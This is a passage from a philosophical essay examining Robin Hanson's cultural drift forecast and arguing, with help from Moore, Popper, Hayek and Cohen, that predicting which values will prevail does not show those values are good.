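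Moore thought people made this mistake partly because they revere laws of nature. Darwin's theory does state a law, that certain creatures will survive under given conditions. But no law guarantees that the survivors will be higher or better than what came before. Moore says Darwin's law would produce decay or human extinction under other conditions. Spiegelman's shrinking strands of viral material are a later example.

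Many philosophers reject Moore's general argument against defining goodness. William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore calls such definitions fallacies before showing that they are false. Others have compared goodness with water. For centuries people knew what "water" meant without knowing that it was H₂O. Goodness may likewise be some natural property, such as whatever helps creatures to flourish, even though that still seems an open question to us.

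Even if these critics are right and goodness is whatever helps creatures flourish, we can't learn whether Hanson's descendants will flourish merely from a forecast that their values will win. The forecast would be enough only for someone who defines goodness as prevailing, and few of the philosophers who disagree with Moore would accept that definition. The distinction between predicting a value and endorsing it is therefore much harder to dispute than Moore's theory of goodness.

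### Popper on siding with the future

The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper argued against people who did come close to that definition. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he uses the name "moral futurism" for the view that what will prevail is therefore right. This view often goes with what Popper called historicism, the belief that history can only end one way. Quillette's *The Open Society and Its New Enemies* (2025) describes how historicism has attracted people from the first Christians to the Marxists. Popper was thinking mainly of Marxists, who held that each class has its own morality and that the working class was bound to win. On this view, a forward-looking person should adopt the working class's morality now.

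Popper compared moral futurism with the doctrine, which he attributed to Hegel, that whatever power now exists is right. Moral futurists make the same claim about whatever power will exist. But if a tyrant's power today doesn't make him right, it is hard to see how his power fifty years from now could. Popper added that whether to accept a morality because it belongs to the future is a moral question, which more information about the future will not answer.

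This argument succeeds, and Hanson's own forecast suggests a further difficulty for the moral futurist, who has to say which future counts. Insular religious farmers might prevail in 2300, firms run by software in 2600, and something stranger after that. If Huxley was right, nothing alive will prevail in the very long run. Anyone who wants to side with the winner must pick a date, and can't justify the choice by saying that the values of that date will prevail, because other values will prevail at other dates.

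Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the king whose family brought about a prophecy by trying to escape it. Suppose a country could either limit births by law or leave families free to grow, and each policy would last if most people believed it would. On the moral futurist's principle, whichever policy people expected to last would be right, so people could make either one right by spreading a rumour that it would last.

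Popper also held that nobody can reliably prophesy the whole course of history. This separate criticism does less damage to Hanson than to Marx, because Hanson's forecast is only conditional. Popper thought that Marx was really moved by moral outrage at how workers lived, whatever his theory implied, and so already had his reasons for wanting socialism before he predicted it.

### When the predicted thing is plainly bad

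Suppose a doctor tells a woman that she has a disease that will certainly kill her within a year. The forecast gives her reasons to make a will, see her brother and give up on learning the cello, but no reason to think that her death will be a good thing.

A Stoic might advise a dying woman to accept what she can't change, since she will suffer less if she stops wishing for something else. That may be good advice, but it's a reason to be calm, and she can be calm and still think that her death is a great loss, as many dying people do. Similarly, if nobody can stop adaptive values from returning, that may be a reason to worry about them less, but it can't show that they are good.

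Tyranny is a closer parallel because it involves other people's values. In the summer of 1940 many people in France concluded that Germany had all but won the war. Suppose they had been right. A teacher who believed it would have had reasons to hide her Jewish pupils, to be careful about what she said in class, and perhaps to seek small concessions from the occupiers, but no reason to become an antisemite. The case for opposing fascism did not depend on the chances of defeating it. Popper wrote *The Open Society* during the same war, while teaching in New Zealand, and called it his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

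The teacher's pupils would go on suffering under the tyranny, while Hanson's descendants would approve of their own values and nobody would be left to complain, but that approval wouldn't be evidence that their values were good. If the tyranny lasted, ran every school, and taught so well that by the third generation every surviving citizen loved it, their approval would show that the schools were effective. If it also counted as evidence that the regime was good, a tyrant could create such evidence simply by teaching people to admire him and his regime. People also learned their present values from somewhere, and whether that should weaken their loyalty to those values is a separate question.

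These parallels show only that we have to judge adaptive values by the same standards we would use if nobody had made a forecast. They leave open whether those values are good. Some of the values in Hanson's forecast, such as love of one's children, clearly are.

### What a forecast can change

A forecast can still properly change what people do. Moore distinguishes the fallacy from several harmless ways of connecting evolution with ethics. One is that evolution may help us discover what is possible and how to attain it. Someone who learns that small families will vanish within ten generations unless countries coordinate can stop making plans that assume they will persist on their own. She may also have to stop comparing a world of farmers' values with the present, if the present can't last, and compare that world with whatever else could realistically follow.

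A forecast can also change where people should spend their effort. Suppose a foundation wants to preserve concern for strangers. It could campaign to keep this value dominant everywhere, with a 2 per cent chance of success. Or it could try to persuade one fast-growing religious group to adopt a milder version, which it considers a quarter as valuable, with a 30 per cent chance of success. The expected value of the campaign is 0.02 of a full success and that of the milder plan is 0.075, so the milder plan is nearly four times better. If the campaign's chance rose to 10 per cent, the campaign would be better. The probabilities come from the forecast, but the goal and the judgement that the milder version is worth a quarter as much come from the foundation's present values.

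Popper had seen people get this kind of calculation badly wrong. In Vienna in 1919, when he was sixteen, police shot several unarmed young demonstrators. He had been close to the Communists, who justified risking such deaths by arguing that capitalism killed more people than the revolution would. Their moral standard, that fewer people should die, did not come from the forecast. They went wrong by risking other people's lives on a prediction they treated as certain.

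In a passage that the Mises Institute quotes, Popper says that people learned from Marx's socialism what order was coming and what part they had in it, but not how to build socialist institutions. A forecast is more useful the more people can learn from it about what depends on them, and Hanson's is useful in this way because he says which freedoms it assumes.

### Whether survival is evidence of merit

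The most plausible way to connect prediction with endorsement is to treat survival as a sign of merit. Moore agrees that this involves no fallacy. What is more evolved might also regularly be better, and then the fact that something is more evolved would be evidence that it is better.

This works only if good values are more likely to prevail than bad ones, either because they are good or because whatever makes them good also helps them survive. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how much depends on that condition.

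| How selection treats good values | Chance that a good value prevails | Chance that a bad value prevails | Confidence that a value is good, if it was 50% before the forecast | If it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours them | 60% | 30% | 67% | 18% |
| Ignores them | 40% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Works against them | 20% | 40% | 33% | 5% |

If selection ignores goodness, learning that a value will prevail gives us no evidence of its merit. Even if good values are twice as likely to prevail as bad ones, someone who was 90 per cent sure that it is bad to care about people only as a means to having descendants should still be 82 per cent sure after learning that this attitude will prevail.

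Moore doubted that survival could ever be a useful guide to what is good, because to establish the connection we would first have to know which things are good, and then we would hardly need evolution to tell us. That goes a little too far, because we would only need to know some of them. We can check a thermometer against ice and boiling water and then use it on a bath. Similarly, if survival tracked merit in the cases where we are confident of our judgment, it would be some evidence of merit in the cases where we are not.

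But survival is an unreliable guide to what is good, judging by the cases where we are confident. It does well on the care of children, cooperation between partners, and many practical customs. People in the Amazon who soak and dry bitter cassava for days avoid cyanide poisoning, though many could not say why the work is necessary. But slave-owning societies also flourished for thousands of years. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for most of a millennium, largely because a girl with unbound feet would struggle to marry, which gave each family a reason to continue as long as the others did. Moore remarks that people took European success against the native peoples of North America as a sign of superiority, when what it showed was "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us." Germs did much of the killing, and the Europeans' partial resistance to them was not a moral achievement.

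The abolition of slavery is an awkward case for this method. It is perhaps the clearest moral improvement of the past few centuries, but it prevailed mostly after 1800, when, according to Hanson, wealth was weakening selection. So its success is not evidence that strong selection favours good values.

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson says that peasant communities often went wrong, but that those which made many mistakes lost out. A community that survived centuries of such selection had probably found workable ways to grow food, raise children and find soldiers, unless it was just lucky, for example in living far from the path of a plague. We should therefore hesitate before discarding its customs, since they may have uses that nobody has noticed. But its survival doesn't show that its customs were morally good, since a community could feed and defend itself for centuries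 while beating its servants.

In the same interview, Hanson says that changes in values usually come at the end of a fight between factions, and that the winners then tell everyone why they should be happy with the result. He asks how far we can trust such stories, and the same question applies to the winners he predicts. He could answer that modern values won by persuasion, while adaptive ones will have to survive real hardship. That is a harder test, but only of the ability to leave successors. It also offers no assurance about the distant future, when conditions may be so different that even the old link between cooperation and success could weaken.

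### Whose problem is cultural drift?

Hanson faced a version of this issue after he spoke about cultural drift at Manifest, a 2024 conference on forecasting and prediction markets. He told the audience that there would be "hell to pay" and that he was scared. In the post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a critic asked from whose perspective drift is a problem, since selection would be working as expected if liberal Western culture died out and the Amish or Mennonites replaced it. Hanson had urged his listeners to look at their culture from outside, but the critic observed that everything he feared was bad from inside it. His fears included centuries of declining population and little innovation, a less liberal world, and the loss of precious things our civilisation has made.

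Hanson replied in the comments that we would lose things we value about our culture if very different cultures replaced it. He compared us to people in the Roman Empire who liked its culture and so should have wanted to prevent its fall and replacement by Christian culture. He said he had talked about an outside view to make people see that the threat comes from outside. The critic answered that this is still not an outside view, because valuing those things is part of belonging to the culture.

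The critic is right that the reason to welcome or resist a predicted change comes from what people already value. If a Roman priestess and a Christian bishop both learned in the year 350 that Christianity would win, she would have a reason to hide the statues and copy the hymns, and he would have a reason to celebrate, because they love different things. Hanson's reply also depends on what his listeners value. They should worry about drift *if* they care about liberty, innovation and the things their civilisation has made. That is a good reason for them to worry, and they had it before anyone mentioned selection. It also counts against welcoming the cultures that will replace theirs.

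Two commenters looked for a reason that doesn't depend on belonging to a particular culture. One suggested that cultures that drift without correction will lose abilities, as organisms do when mutations pile up, and so get worse at achieving whatever they value. If that is true, people with almost any values have a reason to fear drift. But a liberal who accepts this argument can still want a more capable culture for liberal ends. The other proposed migration as an objective measure, since poor people move to rich countries. But migration shows what the migrants prefer, which is again a matter of values. It also ranks cultures in nearly the opposite order from fertility, because many of the countries that attract the most migrants have birth rates well below replacement.

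The outside view helps people see how large the danger is and how soon it may arrive. But an Amish elder could accept the same population figures as Hanson's audience and welcome the future they point to. To persuade his audience that they should want to become more adaptive, Hanson needs to show that adaptation serves something they already care about.

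## Weighing the arguments for making adaptation one's own aim

Since 2023 Hanson has offered several arguments for making adaptation one's own aim. He starts from premises most listeners accept: that some of their values are mistakes, that values change over a lifetime, that old customs contain knowledge, and that they would like their projects to outlast them. He does not rely on the claim that whatever wins is right, which Moore and Popper had already answered.

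### Deciding which influences to keep

In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?* (May 2023), Hanson asks how we can tell what we would want in situations very unlike our own. People take most of their values from the culture around them and mix in temperament, experience and perhaps some thought. These values serve well enough for the choices they usually face. A woman probably knows whether to lend her brother money, but her values would give her little help in deciding whether a mind should be free to split itself into a thousand copies. Hanson expects that she would react to some random surface feature of the question. He thinks most philosophers and futurists do little better, because they project the values of their own time and place onto unfamiliar worlds without asking how those values arose.

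Hanson lists ten sources of evidence about what a person values, including past choices, intuitions about imagined cases, the views of associates, general principles, and theories about what shaped the person. These sources conflict, so anyone who uses them has to treat some of the evidence as error. He compares this to fitting a simple curve through scattered points and treating the points it misses as noise. Suppose a man notices that he gives to beggars on sunny days but not in the rain. He could conclude that he values generosity only in good weather, but he is more likely to decide that he values generosity and that the rain put him off.

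Hanson has to decide how far to carry this kind of correction. At one extreme, he could embrace every accident that has shaped his choices, even the weather. At the other, he could see himself as a product of natural selection, of both genes and culture, whose core value is to keep winning. He would then treat everything else about himself as a guess about how to win, and drop it on learning that it no longer worked. Most people stand somewhere in between, and keep their love of music or their sense of fairness whether or not it still helps them win. Hanson can't find a satisfactory principle for choosing a place in between. He finds it hard to accept embracing every accident, so he leans towards winning at natural selection. He grants that this might feel awkward, and asks readers for other principled options.

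The lack of a sharp line doesn't force anyone to an extreme, just as being unable to name the minute when dusk becomes night doesn't force us to conclude that it is always night. But Hanson can fairly reply that dusk varies along a single scale, and people agree about its two ends. A mother's example, a fever, a war and a run of advertisements differ in kind, so we would need to know what makes an influence worth keeping before we could draw even a blurred line between them. The issue is then whether anything other than success in selection can tell us which influences are worth keeping.

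A person can decide which of her values to keep by checking whether they fit together. She compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles and revises whichever she is less sure of until they agree, a state the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A man might discover that he distrusts people with a certain accent because a boy who had it bullied him at school, and that he loves the sea because his father took him fishing. Both attitudes are accidents. He drops the distrust because it clashes with his belief that one should judge people by what they do, but he goes on loving the sea, since that conflicts with nothing else he cares about. He tests both attitudes the same way, without asking which would bring him more descendants.

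A weakness of this method is that two careful people could arrive at different values by considering the same cases in different orders. One of Hanson's readers first met the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. In that version he only had to pull a lever, and he said he would. When the next version required him to push a man off a bridge, he felt that consistency obliged him to do that too, and he spent his twenties trying to live as a utilitarian, always acting for the greatest total good. He thinks he would probably have refused both if he had heard the bridge version first. But someone who knows that order matters can work through the cases both ways, and any remaining disagreement seems less bad than giving up everything that doesn't help one to win.

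Aiming at success in selection also requires choices that the theory of selection doesn't settle. Hanson counts the spread of both genes and memes, which are ideas that pass from mind to mind, but the theory gives a childless preacher with ten thousand converts no reason to care about one rather than the other. It is also unclear why selection should matter more than our other origins. Chance spread many of our genes, and stars made the carbon and oxygen in our bodies, but nobody takes chance or nuclear fusion as a core value. Hanson could answer that selection, unlike chance or fusion, makes things that look designed for a purpose. But on Darwin's account nobody designed them, so a person who ignores that apparent purpose isn't failing a designer.

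Selection also leaves people with values that they have reason to correct. In *Evolution, culture, and the irrationality of the emotions*, Sripada and Stich (2004) trace values to genes, the environment and culture, and argue that each can give people irrational values. Someone who accepts this has reason to examine values from all three sources by the same standards, and no obvious reason to use one source as the standard for the others.

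A commenter under the post doubted that there was anything to discover. He saw no inconsistency in admitting that one's values depend on one's biology, place and time, and still applying them to very different futures. Unless some moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks, he wrote, the question resembles deciding whether to eat a piece of cake. Remembering what one would advise a friend may or may not change one's mind, and neither response is more correct. If the commenter is right, Hanson can care only about winning, but he has no argument that anyone else should.

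Another commenter described two possible futures. In the first, our descendants are mouse-like rodents that can't think, but an alien race likes them, carries them all over the galaxy, and will keep them from dying out for millions of years. In the second, our descendants are intelligent people who also last for millions of years, but there are far fewer of them and the aliens confine them to Earth. The rodents do much better by the standard of natural selection. The commenter expected Hanson to choose the people anyway, and concluded that he must care what his descendants are like as well as how many there are. If he counts intelligence, he needs a reason not to count honesty and kindness too.

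Hanson could object that animals who depend on the favour of others have poor prospects, but in the example the rodents are as safe as the people. He could also choose the rodents and treat his preference for thinking descendants as one more error. That would be consistent, but it fits badly with his comparison to curves. A curve is credible because it passes close to most of the points, especially the ones we measured best, and few judgements about the distant future are held more firmly than that a galaxy of pampered mice would be a poor exchange for humanity. He may want many descendants who can think, but then his aim already includes something besides success.

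Hanson has also made a case for adaptation that avoids the question of who we are. Judging a culture without borrowing its own values requires a standard from outside it, and he regards biological adaptation as the available objective one. A reader with four children replied that the height of a culture's buildings is also objective. Hanson answered that adaptation has determined which cultures have ever existed. The reader pointed out that inclusive fitness, roughly a person's success in passing on genes directly or through relatives, has likewise determined which individuals have ever existed, and that this didn't explain why he should care about his own fitness. He also doubted that anyone can evaluate values without presupposing some. People can still doubt each of their values in turn while relying on the others, as the man with the childhood bully did when he changed his mind.

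### Whether we already value adaptation

Hanson also argues, more boldly, that adaptation (he writes "adaption" and means the tendency to be selected) is already everyone's deepest value. He starts from standard decision theory, in which a rational agent's beliefs change but its values stay fixed. A commuter who learns that the trains are on strike and takes the bus has changed her plans, but she still values getting to work. Yet people often seem to change their values. Within a few decades, for example, millions of people stopped thinking homosexuality was wrong. Because Hanson accepts the standard theory, he infers that what changed in such cases were subgoals, which people revise to serve a deeper value that stays constant. He proposes that this deeper value is adaptation.

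The inference depends on the assumption that people fit decision theory, which describes a perfectly consistent agent. If people's ultimate values sometimes change, they are not such agents, and we learn nothing about a hidden constant value by insisting that they must be. If no change in a person's values could ever count as a change in the ultimate ones, the claim can't be tested. Even if there is a constant value, it isn't obviously adaptation. One reader considered a person who adjusts her surface preferences to rise in the eyes of others, and observed that her core value would be status.

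A more basic objection is that selection gives creatures drives, but these are seldom drives for fitness. People who felt hungry ate, and left more descendants than people who didn't, but a hungry person wants food. Selection works across many individuals and generations, while a value guides one person's choices, so the two aren't the same even though selection produced the value. Hanson conceded as much about present-day humans in *On Evolved Values*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, makes the same point more warmly in *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*. He marvels that hundreds of millions of years of a "death tournament" produced parents, steadfast friends, true altruists and artists who sacrifice themselves for their art, all of whom love many things "other than genes".

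The test of full information, which separates values from false beliefs, counts against the claim. If parents valued descendants above everything, many would have another child after reading the Uppsala findings, and many men would volunteer to donate sperm. Probably few people would do either. Hanson could reply that people don't always recognise their deepest values, which is true. A man who has always said he wanted promotion may get it, feel miserable, and realise that he wanted his father's approval. But his misery is evidence that he wanted something else, and contented parents of two show no such sign.

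The dreamtime thesis itself counts against the argument. If everyone's deepest value were adaptation, people who have small families would only be mistaken about how to achieve it. Hanson could then accuse rich societies of false beliefs, but he would have to drop his charge that their values are maladaptive.

Even someone who sincerely tried to be adaptive would find that the aim splits into several, because what spreads one part of a person's DNA may not spread the rest. The biologist W. D. Hamilton, who worked out how selection can favour helping relatives, wrote that he stopped thinking of himself as a unified whole after learning about conflict between genes within one body, and that this helped him understand some of the conflict he felt within himself. In mice, a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype passes to roughly nine in ten of a male carrier's offspring instead of the usual half,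 although males with two copies are sterile or die before birth. The same mating can therefore spread one stretch of a mouse's DNA while reducing the chances that the rest is passed on. A man passes his X chromosome only to his daughters, his Y chromosome only to his sons, and his mitochondrial DNA to neither.

This shows that a person has no single built-in aim called "adaptation" to follow. But this matters less in practice, since nearly all of a man's genes would do better if he had a fourth child. The conflict between genes and culture matters much more. The preference for small families spreads well through schools but badly through births, so a person told only to be adaptive can't know whether to teach or to have more children.

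### The wisdom in inherited customs

In 2026 Hanson advised his readers to make their peace with Darwin, as others might advise them to make their peace with God. He says the religious advice could mean that God is too powerful to fight, that God has a legitimate claim to obedience, or that God gave people the values by which they might oppose him and understands those values better than they do. Hanson carries over the points about power and the source of values, but he offers nothing to match the legitimate claim to obedience, which is the part that would turn a prediction into an endorsement.

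The argument about the source of our values has substance. Hanson describes natural selection as a search through packages of habits and values, with each living person carrying one of the current bets. Selection has responded to many things that the person never notices, so an inherited package may be a better bet than its owner thinks. Soaking cassava was one example, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* gives another from arrow-making. A right-handed archer must use feathers from the left wing of a bird, preferably an upland goose. He lashes them to the shaft with sinews from the back of a guanaco, a relative of the llama, after smoothing and thinning the sinews with water and saliva. No clever hunter reasoned all this out, because if one could have, clever European explorers should have managed it too.

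Custom is a good guide only while conditions stay much as they were. The economist Nunn (2022) finds that relying on tradition can be an effective way to decide, and that people will settle into it, but that it brings mismatch whenever the world changes, because traits evolve slowly. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that in each generation there is a chance p that conditions change so that a custom no longer fits, and that a custom which doesn't fit has a chance c of being put right. In the long run the custom fits in this share of generations:

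c / (p + c)

The figures below come from invented values of p and c.

| | Customs correct themselves quickly (c is 1 in 5) | Customs correct themselves slowly (c is 1 in 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions change about once in 50 generations | 91% | 50% |
| Conditions change about once in 3 generations | 38% | 6% |

A farmer who could work out the right practice for himself seven times in ten would do better to follow custom in the top left of the table and to think for himself everywhere else. According to Hanson's theory of cultural drift, we are moving from the top left to the bottom right as the world changes faster and selection weakens. At the end of his advice about Darwin, he writes that selection is now "unusually broken", which makes conscious analysis unusually good at finding out how to be more adaptive, compared with following inherited values and instincts. If he is right, the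 argument from accumulated wisdom is at its weakest now, when he asks people to act on it.

The argument for trusting old customs keeps some of its force, because some conditions have hardly changed. Babies still need holding, people still grieve, and partners still cheat each other when nobody is looking, so customs about these things may well contain lessons that nobody has written down. But customs about family size developed when many children died young, and they tell us little about how many to have now. The preferences that replaced them are two or three generations old and have hardly been tested.

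Hanson's writing is mixed on whether analysis can do better. In *More Fatal Conceits* he says that the usual styles of rational analysis have been "quite inadequate" to the task of changing morals while keeping a culture adaptive, and that improving them looks quite hard. Analysis could still do better, since inherited instinct may be even worse. In the model, someone who reasons correctly only three times in ten would do better than custom in the bottom right of the table and worse everywhere else.

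Another objection, from one of Hanson's readers, is that conscious analysis also depends on selection to correct it. Selection exposes errors by removing the people who make them. If it no longer does so, analysis could become more and more consistent while its errors go uncorrected. Hanson seems to accept the principle, since he titled a September 2026 post "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift". A farmer who reasons badly about when to plant will find out at harvest, but a government that reasons badly about marriage may not find out for a century. Hanson has answered a similar challenge by arguing that the four quantities in his theory are enough to conclude that drift is likely, without judging any particular norm. That seems right, but a person who knows only that many of her norms are probably drifting still doesn't know which to change.

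*More Fatal Conceits* is mainly about the economist Friedrich Hayek, who made the best-known case for trusting inherited rules. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek argued that cultural evolution had given people money, property, competitive markets and the morals to match, and that these use more information than any planner could. Socialism, he thought, appeals to older moral instincts that this order had suppressed, and flatters people about how much they can achieve by reason. (Scholars dispute how much of the book he wrote himself, because he fell ill in 1985 and his editor, William Bartley, prepared it for publication.)

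Hanson finds a gap in this argument. Hayek admits that cultural evolution has often led simpler societies to prevent markets, and governments to hinder them. It also seems to have produced the modern interest in socialism. Someone who trusts cultural evolution could therefore conclude that the present drift away from markets is adaptive. Hanson says that Hayek actually relies on economic theory and the link between capitalism and wealth, which let him conclude that abandoning markets would bring down our civilisation and cause many deaths and much suffering. That would be bad more because of the suffering than because cultural evolution had gone astray.

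The diagnosis applies equally to Hanson. He offers drift as the missing explanation of why people are now so vulnerable to bad moral appeals, and it may be a good one, but the consequences are still bad because of the suffering. A reply in the thread under *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* makes the same appeal to suffering, on the grounds that our culture is now so global that its fall would be widely destructive. Anyone who cares about suffering can accept this without caring about adaptation.

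Hayek was also less devoted to tradition than his reputation suggests. He thought reason could examine and reject inherited morals, cautiously and piece by piece, and he expected substantial changes in sexual morality because new factual knowledge had removed some of the reasons for the old rules. Hanson replies that such piecemeal reasoning has failed over the last few centuries. His evidence is mostly low fertility, which would persuade Hayek only if he agreed with Hanson about what counts as failure.

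The argument from wisdom also doesn't support Hanson's recommendation. The packages that survived long trials contain love of children, piety, loyalty to neighbours and many rules about food, but almost none contain the aim of leaving as many descendants as possible. A person who trusts them should love her children as her grandmother did, whereas a person who takes winning as her core value, as Hanson is inclined to, should treat that love as a guess about what wins and drop it if it stops helping her win. To cover the remaining cases, Hanson suggests that even acts that defy evolution may be adaptive in ways we don't understand. But if a couple's decision to have no children may also be adaptive, the argument gives them no reason to choose either way.

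### Aims that need someone to carry them

Hanson's most persuasive case starts from what people want for the future. In *The Biggest Innovations Are Adaptive* he argues that nobody can promote a goal very far into the future unless some creatures there hold it, and that such creatures will exist only if they are adaptive enough. *Neo Social Darwinism* makes the argument more carefully. Hanson takes no position on the old social Darwinism, which tried to apply the survival of the fittest to society, but he makes a related claim. To promote most things long after her death, a person needs to promote something now that will either last until then or lead to other things that last. Natural selection is our main account of what lasts, so it can help her choose what to promote.

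Suppose a woman cares above all that rainforests still exist in 2500, and has no children because she thinks more people would harm the forests. If children often take up their parents' concerns, she is reducing the number of people who will defend the forests later and increasing the influence of families who don't care. Unless she wins enough converts to make up for it, her choice works against her own aim. She can see this problem without believing that adaptation is good.

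The careful version is rightly limited to "most things", because some goals stay achieved even when nobody holds them any longer. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Children in 2500 can be free of smallpox even if nobody by then cares about public health, so long as nobody releases the virus. People can also serve a goal they don't share. A town council may maintain a medieval cathedral because tourists pay to see it, and so serve the purposes of a mason who worked on it, even if nobody on the council shares his faith.

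Moreover, many values are not about the future of the world. A man who sits with his dying mother every evening wants her not to be alone. If his family line ends with him and people in 2500 leave the old to die by themselves, he may be sorry to hear it, but he hasn't failed, because he never meant his visits to spread a custom. Likewise, a couple who have no children because they like quiet evenings get what they wanted. Their value would be self-defeating only if they had also wanted couples like them to populate the future.

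Someone might object that a value can't be sound if humanity would end were everybody to hold it. But few childless people think everyone should be childless, just as dentists don't think everyone should be a dentist. The objection does apply to someone who thinks having children is always wrong. She wouldn't regard the end of humanity as a defeat, though, so the objection doesn't show that she contradicts herself. Most of us have other reasons to disagree with her.

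Some values concern both how one acts and how the world turns out. A Quaker may refuse to fight because he thinks killing is wrong for him, and also hope for a world without war. If refusing to fight leaves the world to people who like fighting, a world without war becomes less likely, and he has to decide how much of that hope to give up to avoid killing. Hanson's argument makes this tradeoff clear, but it gives him no reason to stop thinking that killing is wrong.

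Even where the argument applies, it supports adaptation only as a means. Suppose the woman who loves rainforests can help one of two groups. The first has a 95 per cent chance of lasting until 2500, but only a 10 per cent chance of still caring about forests if it does. The second has a 50 per cent chance of lasting and a 60 per cent chance of still caring if it does. If adaptation were her aim, she would back the first group. But her cause has about a 10 per cent chance of surviving through the first group and a 30 per cent chance through the second, so she should back the second, even though it is less adaptive.

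Hanson argues that an innovation tied to one goal loses its value when that goal disappears, while one that helps people adapt in general stays useful longer. But general usefulness doesn't make something a good final aim. Money is useful for almost any purpose, yet a miser who pursues only money never gets the things that make it worth having. A reader of the post described a hard choice between having fewer descendants who share our particular goals and having more who don't. Hanson replied that he had written the post to call attention to that trade-off. So he recognises that pursuing adaptation can mean giving up some of our particular goals, but his arguments don't settle how much those goals should count.

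| Argument | What it would establish, if sound | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| We find no principled place to stop correcting our values short of success in selection | A person could consistently judge all her values by whether they help her to win | Whether reflection on her values as a whole sorts them just as well, and whether to count genes or converts |
| Values that change must be subgoals of a constant one, which is adaptation | People who act maladaptively are making mistakes by their own standards | Why well-informed people would still choose small families, and which of a person's genes or ideas should count |
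| Inherited customs record trials we can't see | People should hesitate before dropping a custom that nobody can explain | Which customs still fit after conditions have changed, and whether the things they preserve are good |
| A value that loses its holders defeats itself | People with aims for the distant future need successors, or something else that lasts, to carry them | Values about how to live now, and how much of an aim to give up so that the rest survives |

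## Deciding whether a passing value still deserves loyalty

A nurse in Oslo gives a tenth of her pay to a charity that protects people in Malawi from malaria. Hanson's arguments for making adaptation one's aim haven't persuaded her, but his picture of history bothers her. In most past centuries hardly anyone gave money to people they would never meet, and if he is right, hardly anyone will in the distant future. She apparently cares about strangers because she happens to live in a rich country at a rich time, and she wonders whether she should care less now that she knows this.

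People who think she should are relying on genealogical debunking, the argument that a belief or value loses its standing because of how people came to hold it. The challenge is that the nurse may have no good reason to trust her own values. Nobody is asking her to admire whatever wins, so Moore's and Popper's replies don't help her much.

### Three meanings of "anomaly"

Someone who calls present values an anomaly may mean that they are rare across history, that they won't last long, or that unusual conditions produce them. These claims are easy to confuse, and Hanson's image of a dream suggests all three.

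Whether to trust what people see under rare and brief conditions depends on how those conditions affect their ability to see. In May 1919 astronomers photographed the stars around the sun during a total eclipse, to test Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends light. Few people had ever made such observations, the darkness lasted only minutes, and the work depended on the moon passing exactly in front of the sun. None of this was a reason to distrust the photographs, because the moon blocked the glare that normally hides those stars. A man with a high fever who sees insects crawling over the ceiling is also in a rare and brief state, but he should distrust what he sees because the fever impairs his perception.

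A value's rarity matters mainly as a sign that other people disagreed with it. If most people who ever lived would have thought the nurse's gift foolish, she has some reason to ask whether they knew something she doesn't. But a thousand villagers who took their opinion from one priest add little to the priest's opinion, and most farmers of the past had no means of helping people on another continent, so they never had to decide whether to do it. Counting heads also has the strange result that, if the descendants Hanson forecasts fill the galaxy, the opinions of people who don't yet exist will outweigh those of everyone who has lived so far.

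Whether a short life counts against a value depends on how the value ends. Doctors gave up bleeding most of their patients after they found that it didn't help, so the end of that practice is evidence against it. Cornish died out as an everyday language because parents raised their children to speak English, which isn't evidence that anything was wrong with Cornish grammar. Hanson expects present values to end much as Cornish did, because their holders will leave fewer successors. If he predicted instead that people would calmly think through the case for helping strangers and reject it, the nurse should want to hear their reasons.

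The remaining possibility is that unusual conditions have distorted her judgement, as fever distorts the sick man's. Only this sense of "anomaly" could seriously undermine her value, and most of the philosophical argument is about it.

### Whether the thought loosens commitment

Learning where a value came from might weaken someone's commitment to it even if it shouldn't. A pianist who starts thinking about her fingers in the middle of a piece may stumble, although she was playing well. So if the nurse gives less after reading Hanson, that doesn't show she has a reason to.

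Liane Young and A. J. Durwin came close to the first in *Moral realism as moral motivation* (2013). A canvasser collecting for poor children asked some people in the street whether they agreed that certain things are simply right or wrong wherever one comes from. He asked others whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our morals, so that moral questions have no absolute right answers. A control group heard neither question. People asked the question about right and wrong were about twice as likely to donate as people in either other group.

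The result is less worrying than it first looks, because the suggestion of moral facts raised donations, while people who heard about culture and upbringing gave about as often as people who heard nothing. The question about upbringing also combined two ideas that the nurse can separate. She can accept that her upbringing shaped her values without accepting that moral questions have no right answers. The study measured a single decision on the street, a minute after a question, and psychologists have often failed to reproduce effects of that kind. It therefore tells us little about what happens to a commitment that someone has lived with for years.

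In ordinary life, people seem to keep most of their commitments even when they know where those commitments came from. Many people know they are Catholics or socialists because their parents were, and they remain so.

### Cohen's twins

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen found this puzzling, partly because it was true of him. He grew up in a communist family in Montreal and was still an uncompromising egalitarian decades later. In *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000), he imagines identical twins separated at birth, one raised as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet at twenty, each has already learned to answer the other's arguments. But each realises that if she had grown up in her sister's home, she would almost certainly have her sister's faith. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for both of them to keep their beliefs. He adds that an imaginary twin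 should trouble the rest of us just as much as a real one.

He turns the story into an argument:

1. It isn't rational to believe one thing rather than a rival when you know you lack good reason to prefer it.
2. You lack good reason to prefer it if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than those of people who believe the rival.
3. Many people who believe what their upbringing taught them can see, if they are honest, that their grounds are no better than those of people with a different upbringing.
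4. So their beliefs are irrational.

Cohen isn't sure that the argument is sound, because we don't normally think that a thoughtful Presbyterian is irrational, but he finds it hard to say which premise is false. He claims that upbringing explains the difference between her beliefs and her Catholic sister's, not that she believes without reasons. She may have reflected on her faith for years, and the beliefs the sisters share may rest on excellent evidence. Someone who learned as a child that the earth is round needn't be troubled by a twin who believes it is flat, because he can show that his own grounds are better.

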